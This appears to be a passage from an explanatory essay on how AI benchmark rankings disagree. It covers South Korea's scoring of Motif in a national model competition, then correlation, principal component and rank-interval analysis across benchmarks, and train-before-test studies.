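Motif lost most of its ground with the users, who scored it 4.6 points below the average of the other three teams. The experts scored it 2.2 points below the average of the other three. Its lead in benchmarks was only 2.8 points. Upstage came second overall without having the highest score in any of the five parts.

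The conversion of the index scores also worked against Motif. The ministry seems to have divided each score by four, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index to about 4 points in the competition. Even Claude Opus 5, which scored 63 in August, would have received less than 16 of the 25 points.

### Other ways to add up the points

The table also shows the totals under four other rules. In the second row, the Korean benchmark has zero weight. In the third, experts and users keep their official proportions but share only 40 points. The fourth leaves out users and rescales the remaining points to 100. The fifth keeps the official weights but gives the best entrant on the index all 25 points and the others a proportional share.

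| Rule | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| Index worth all 40 benchmark points | 62.4 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 60.0 | Motif |
| Benchmarks worth 60 points | 65.6 | 65.5 | 63.2 | 64.4 | LG |
| No user scores | 68.7 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 68.9 | LG |
| Best entrant gets full index points | 80.4 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 78.9 | LG |

Motif would have overtaken LG if benchmarks had counted for more than about 55% of the total instead of 40%, and it would have come first at about 68%. Without the user scores, it would have nearly tied with Upstage for first place. Motif would still have come last without the expert scores, so the user scores mattered more.

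The fifth rule keeps every weight the same and puts LG last only because it widens the gaps between index scores. The ministry could defend either conversion, but the choice between them decided which team would be eliminated.

### The argument over benchmaxxing

Motif's rank on the index had already led to accusations of benchmaxxing, or training to the test, and there were reasons for suspicion. Only about a fifth of version 4.1.1 of the index relied on private questions or answers, and Jang notes that some companies sell data designed to raise scores on particular benchmarks. Motif also did worse on the Korean benchmark, where it earned 12.7 points (its 24.6 for benchmarks minus its 11.9 for the index), below the four-team average of 13.05.

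But that result is weak evidence. NIA's test covers subjects such as safety, Korean and following instructions, so Motif could be worse at these without having trained for the index. SK Telecom also led Motif by only 0.7 points out of 15.

Other evidence favors Motif. *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that Motif led the four entrants in six of the index's nine categories, so a leak from a single test cannot explain its lead. *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif’s Elimination* (Kim, 2026) reports that a review of the index results found no sign of memorization or overfitting. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, called Motif's technology world-class and said the accusations had played no part in the marks. The review makes leaked answers less likely, but practice on similar tasks can raise a score without leaving memorized answers for a reviewer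 to find.

Jung (2026) reported in the newspaper Electronic Times that Ryu attributed the elimination to usability, on which Motif scored lower than the others. Supporters of this approach argue that benchmarks cannot show how useful a model is in practice. Seo quotes Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, who said a gap between benchmarks and practical usability was inevitable and warned against relying too heavily on test scores.

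Critics blamed the scoring formula. Kim (2026), in *National AI Team Fails at 'Point Allocation Design'*, questioned the purpose of a technology project in which experts and users award 60 of the 100 points. Others in the industry argued that benchmarks are still necessary to compare reasoning and practical skills objectively. A model's tone or speed, or a company's reputation, can sway a panel, and a benchmark can help reveal that bias.

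The published figures weaken the claim that Motif lost because of the public's whims. No team scored above 11.6 with the AI startup heads or above 7.6 with the public. Given these maximums and the averages, Motif must have received between 7.3 and 8.8 of 15 points from the startup heads and between 5.3 and 6.8 of 10 from the public. Both panels scored it below average, and at least half of its shortfall came from the startup heads.

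Chance is also unlikely to explain the startup heads' marks. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of 49 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.4, and Motif was at least 1.7 points below the four-team average. A shared bias could still have affected the result. If the users knew which company made each model, they might have favored household names such as LG and SK Telecom. But Upstage, a startup like Motif, scored about 4 points higher than Motif with users.

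### Motif's objection and the third round

The ministry first published only averages and gaps. *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot* (Park, 2026) complained that outsiders could see who had advanced but could hardly verify why. Motif objected to the evaluation but was not reinstated. In a ZDNet Korea column about the objection, Lee Seung-hyun (2026) wrote that the ministry released all four teams' totals on August 27 without advance notice.

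The ministry said the third round would go ahead and select two teams, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation*. It increased support for the three remaining teams to 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. But Bizhankook's *DOK-PA-MO Round 2* reported that the government planned to review the format, the level of support and even the goal of the final selection. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reported that one possibility was to concentrate resources on a single large model. This discussion was mainly about whether South Korea could keep up with the leading foreign models, which a fairer formula would not settle.

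Astra's low score in September gave critics another reason to question the index's role in the third round. By then, Artificial Analysis had increased the share of private tests. Running all four Korean models on the newer version would have helped check the accusation against Motif, because a model trained for the published questions should lose more of its lead than one that was not.

### When the index is at fault

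The two cases are different kinds of evidence about an index. Epoch AI's graders applied one rubric to every model's finished work. South Korea's experts also judged the teams and their plans, so their marks cannot show that the Intelligence Index mismeasured Motif 3. A government may reasonably prefer a team it expects to contribute more to the country's industry, even if another team has the better model.

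The Korean users are more relevant because they tried the models themselves. Their low marks could mean that Motif's index score was inflated, or that Motif 3 was good at the index's difficult tasks but unpleasant to use for ordinary ones. Six of the nine tests in version 4.1.1 covered science, programming, expert questions or factual recall, which are probably a small part of what members of the public ask a chatbot.

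Testers could separate these explanations by having experts mark the answers that produced the index score. GDPval-AA, which made up 20% of that version of the index, is well suited to this. Its tasks come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, but Artificial Analysis uses AI graders. If professionals who did not know which model had written each answer ranked the four Korean models differently from the AI graders, the grading would be at fault. If they agreed with the AI graders, the disagreement with the user panels would have to come from the choice of tasks or from what the users valued.

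The best check on Epoch AI's result is to repeat the comparison with new tasks and other graders. If Fable 5.2 kept a large lead across many kinds of office work, an index on which it ties with Astra would be missing something important about general capability. If the lead appeared only in work like Epoch AI's, the index could be right about the average and still be a poor guide for Epoch AI. Astra's first place on GDPx makes a narrow lead more plausible, but SemiAnalysis also covered only a selection of fields.

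Experts can also disagree about quality, so a measure that depends less on opinion would help. Epoch AI could record how many minutes its staff need to make each draft publishable. If Fable 5.2's drafts took 30 minutes to fix and Astra's took 60, the difference would matter to an employer even if the graders' preferences had influenced their scores. If both took an hour, the 17-point gap would be little help in judging which model saves more work.

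## How far rankings disagree across many benchmarks

Most studies of many models and benchmarks find that a model that does well on one benchmark also does well on others. Disagreement can look more common than it is because rankings that contradict each other attract attention.

Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, so a model's rank in mathematics is a fairly good guide to its rank in coding. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found similar agreement on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. Among 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study, every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79. (Some entries are the same model at different effort settings.)

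Zhu's figure of 0.79 is a Spearman correlation, which compares models' positions in two lists and is usually higher than Kendall's tau. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a tau of about 0.6. Two benchmarks would then rank about 80% of model pairs in the same order and reverse the other 20%.

### One component behind many scores

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in a table of scores a single number per model can reproduce. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, called the first component. With 10 benchmarks, the first component would explain 100% of the variance, or spread, in the scores if every benchmark spaced the models in the same way, and little more than 10% if the benchmarks had nothing in common. The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains as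 much of the remaining variance as possible.

In Zhu's data, the first component explains 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and 10 benchmarks, also from Artificial Analysis, and attributed 75% of the variance to one factor. These percentages largely follow from the correlations between benchmarks, so they are not independent evidence of agreement. If 12 benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.79, the first component would explain (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or 81%, of the variance.

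Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a 2025 analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explained only about half the variance in scores. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so it works like a general score. The second component separated models by type of strength, with positive weights on tests in which models act as agents, such as OSWorld, and negative weights on two vision tests and FrontierMath's hardest tier. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

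This second component was barely larger than one that random data would produce, and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models. But the component fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents at the time.

Epoch AI gives two possible reasons for the large first component. One underlying ability may improve everything a model does, or developers may improve many separate abilities together because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Claude's strength as an agent had not made it exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the abilities are separate, rankings should differ where developers' priorities differ, as may have happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro and science.

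The size of the first component also depends on which models and benchmarks are included. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes conflicting findings about the number of components to changing sets of models and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component of four older benchmarks fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once reasoning models arrived. However, the later period has only four models, and random scores for so few would typically give a first component of around 60%.

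### Newer models beat older ones almost everywhere

Much of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the date trend cut that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. With 96 entries, though, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 points.

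A customer usually chooses among current models, so the agreement that matters to them is probably lower than the headline figures. Zhu also predicted scores on each of four work-related benchmarks from scores on the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between entries, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain disappeared with some prediction methods, but it suggests that the variation outside the main component is not all noise.

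### How 95% and 0.29 can both be true

In the September 2026 cybersecurity audit *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, one component explains 95% of the variance across 23 tasks and 10 models. But the rankings from the two benchmarks that score software vulnerabilities have a tau of only 0.29, so they disagree on the order of about 16 of the 45 pairs of models.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Ten models take two tests.

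| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 80 |
| B | 83 | 81 |
| C | 82 | 82 |
| D | 81 | 83 |
| E | 80 | 84 |
| F | 24 | 20 |
| G | 23 | 21 |
| H | 22 | 22 |
| I | 21 | 23 |
| J | 20 | 24 |

Both tests put the first five models far above the last five. That gap of about 60 points accounts for nearly all the variance, so the first component explains 99.8% of it. But the tests agree only on the 25 pairs that combine a strong model with a weak one. They order the 20 pairs within the two groups in opposite ways, so tau is (25 − 20) / 45, or 0.11. Either test can be used to avoid a weak model, but they disagree on whether A or E is better.

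Near-equal models contribute almost nothing to the variance and a great deal to tau, which counts every pair equally.

The cybersecurity disagreement also has other causes, and the audit attributes it mostly to the benchmarks' incompatible scoring rules. A component can also summarize 23 tasks even if a few pairs of them disagree. Ten models are too few to measure agreement well. For two unrelated rankings of 10 models, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so 0.29 is hard to distinguish from no agreement, and the true value could also be much higher.

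Even two rankings from the same benchmark can disagree. When the researchers reran MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, with standardized prompts and answer extraction, the new ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.47 with the old one. On the other seven benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.73.

Models with the same score can also earn it on different questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models that scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that any two of them gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions. Which of two such models ranks higher on a new test depends partly on whether the test happens to include more of the kinds of questions that one or the other answers correctly.

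### BenchBench and the choice of models

By 2024, researchers had noticed that the measured agreement between benchmarks depends on which models they compare. Creators of a new benchmark often try to validate it by showing that it ranks models much as an established one does. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined this practice in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, using data on more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, and released BenchBench, a software package for it.

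They found that the tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they included. Agreement was lower for models next to each other in rank than for models drawn at random, and different benchmarks almost never had the same top three. The made-up table shows an extreme case of the same effect, with tau falling from 0.11 to −1 when only models A to E are included.

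Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing at least 10 randomly chosen models, using the combined results of several benchmarks as the reference, and reporting agreement separately for small groups of neighboring models. The standard deviation of their results fell from 0.31 to 0.10 when they used the first two practices and a threshold based on how well other benchmarks agree.

Some studies still compare rankings of only a few models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, compares its ranking of five models with outside leaderboards. Tau was 0.60 with Chatbot Arena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0 with BrowseComp, a test of web research. Five models make only 10 pairs, so each drop of 0.20 reflects just one more reversed pair. Two random rankings would reach 0.60 or more about 12% of the time, so the study rightly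 treats the numbers as descriptive.

### Where in the list the order is least stable

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, looked at which parts of a ranking benchmarks disagree on. They used five benchmarks that test whether a model helps with harmful requests, and scored the models' answers to each benchmark's prompts with all five scoring methods. They left one method out of the rankings because it labeled nearly every answer unsafe. The other four methods gave 20 rankings of the same 13 open-weight models, from least safe to safest.

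Google's Gemma 2 ranked among the three safest models in every ranking. Two models altered to stop them refusing requests always ranked among the four least safe. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 moved much more. The standard deviations of their ranks were 1.3 to 2.6 places, compared with at most 0.8 for the other six models. One model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine positions.

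Changing the scoring method seemed to affect the rankings more than changing the prompts did, though the evidence from 13 models is weak. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

Ranks at the ends of the list are more stable partly because a model in first or last place can move in only one direction, while a model in seventh can move up or down. The study also included models so clearly strong or weak that almost any test would place them correctly. Ayyagari likewise found that AI graders disagree most about the middle of the list.

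First place on a public leaderboard can still change easily. Rankings are unstable wherever scores are close, and on a list of leading models, such as Arena's, scores are often close at the top.

### A range of ranks for each model

Neuhof and Benjamini compare models in pairs to find each model's range of plausible ranks, called a rank confidence interval. A model's best plausible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it.

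Suppose six models take a test on which any lead of 5 points or more is statistically significant.

| Model | Score | Significantly better models | Significantly worse models | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 90 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| L | 84 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| M | 82 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| N | 81 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| O | 70 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| P | 60 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

An ordinary leaderboard would list L, M and N as second, third and fourth, although the test cannot tell them apart.

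Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model is equal to 14 others, and each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, the chance of at least one error is 51% when the comparisons are independent. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore require stronger evidence for each comparison. Intervals that must hold for every model at once are even wider, and a reader who picks a model after looking at the leaderboard needs these wider intervals.

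On MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini found that question subject affected the ranking more than prompt wording did, even though they tried 100 wordings. In 27 of the 57 subjects, including virology, at least 14 of the 15 models could plausibly have been in the top three. Such subjects provide almost no information about the models' order. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated gaps of less than 2 percentage points as too small to matter, intervals overlapped even in the analysis that had separated every model.

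### Giving every model the same practice

Wider intervals describe uncertainty but don't correct for differences in training, such as when one model has trained more on tasks that resemble a benchmark's. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from cheating, such as training on leaked questions. But it still makes comparisons misleading, because a weaker model may score higher if it had more of this training.

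In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to remove this advantage. They tested 61 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the same practice examples before testing it on separate questions.

| | Tested directly | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
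| Model pairs that two benchmarks reverse, on average | 24% | 12% |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |

Equal practice raised agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks and halved the number of reversals. This suggests that unequal preparation had caused about half of the disagreement in how the benchmarks ranked these models. The benchmarks seem to measure more similar things than their direct rankings imply.

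The practice seems to have revealed an existing difference between the models rather than created a new order. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how well the models predicted ordinary text before any practice. Among base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the ranking by this measure had an average tau of 0.78 with the rankings after practice. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models, with a tau of 0.51.

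The choice of benchmarks may have strengthened the result. The researchers excluded six because of anomalies during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve with practice. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a range that wide raises agreement both before and after practice.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out another weakness, which is that a model's score after practice can depend on the choice of practice data. On one mathematics test, the score varied by more than 16 points. Their own method needs only one example with a known answer. The model then practices on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often. With this method, scores varied by less than 1 point depending on the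 example chosen.

They used the method to compare a small Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had further trained to reason. When tested directly, the further-trained versions led by an average of 27 points. After all the models had equal practice, the lead almost vanished, although versions trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Some reported gains in reasoning may therefore come mostly from familiarity with the test.

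### Would it work for today's leading models?

Zhang and colleagues tested much smaller models than GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so we can't assume that equal practice would also halve reversals between these two. Leading models have had far more training on common test formats, so equal practice might change their order less. But their developers may have prepared them very unequally for long agent tasks, where practice could matter more.

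The experiment would be difficult to run because some developers do not easily let outsiders train their closed models, and many benchmarks have no practice set. Practice on tasks that take hundreds of steps would also cost far more than practice on multiple-choice questions.

Researchers could start with open-weight models, giving Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the same practice in scientific computing and then retesting them on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Kimi came close to Claude Opus 5.5's score after modest practice, a lack of preparation would be a likely reason for its original low score, as Stephen Hsu suggested. Opus might improve with practice too, so the result would not show which model is better at science once both are prepared.

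Giving every model equal practice, by tuning each one before the test, could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, treats a benchmark as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks have no outcome in which no developer would want to change its strategy. Under certain conditions, tuning every model before the test produces exactly one such outcome, and that outcome ranks the models by their underlying quality.

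That ranking would suit a company that plans to train a model further on its own data. A customer who will use the model without further training needs the direct scores, because the product includes any preparation the developer has done.
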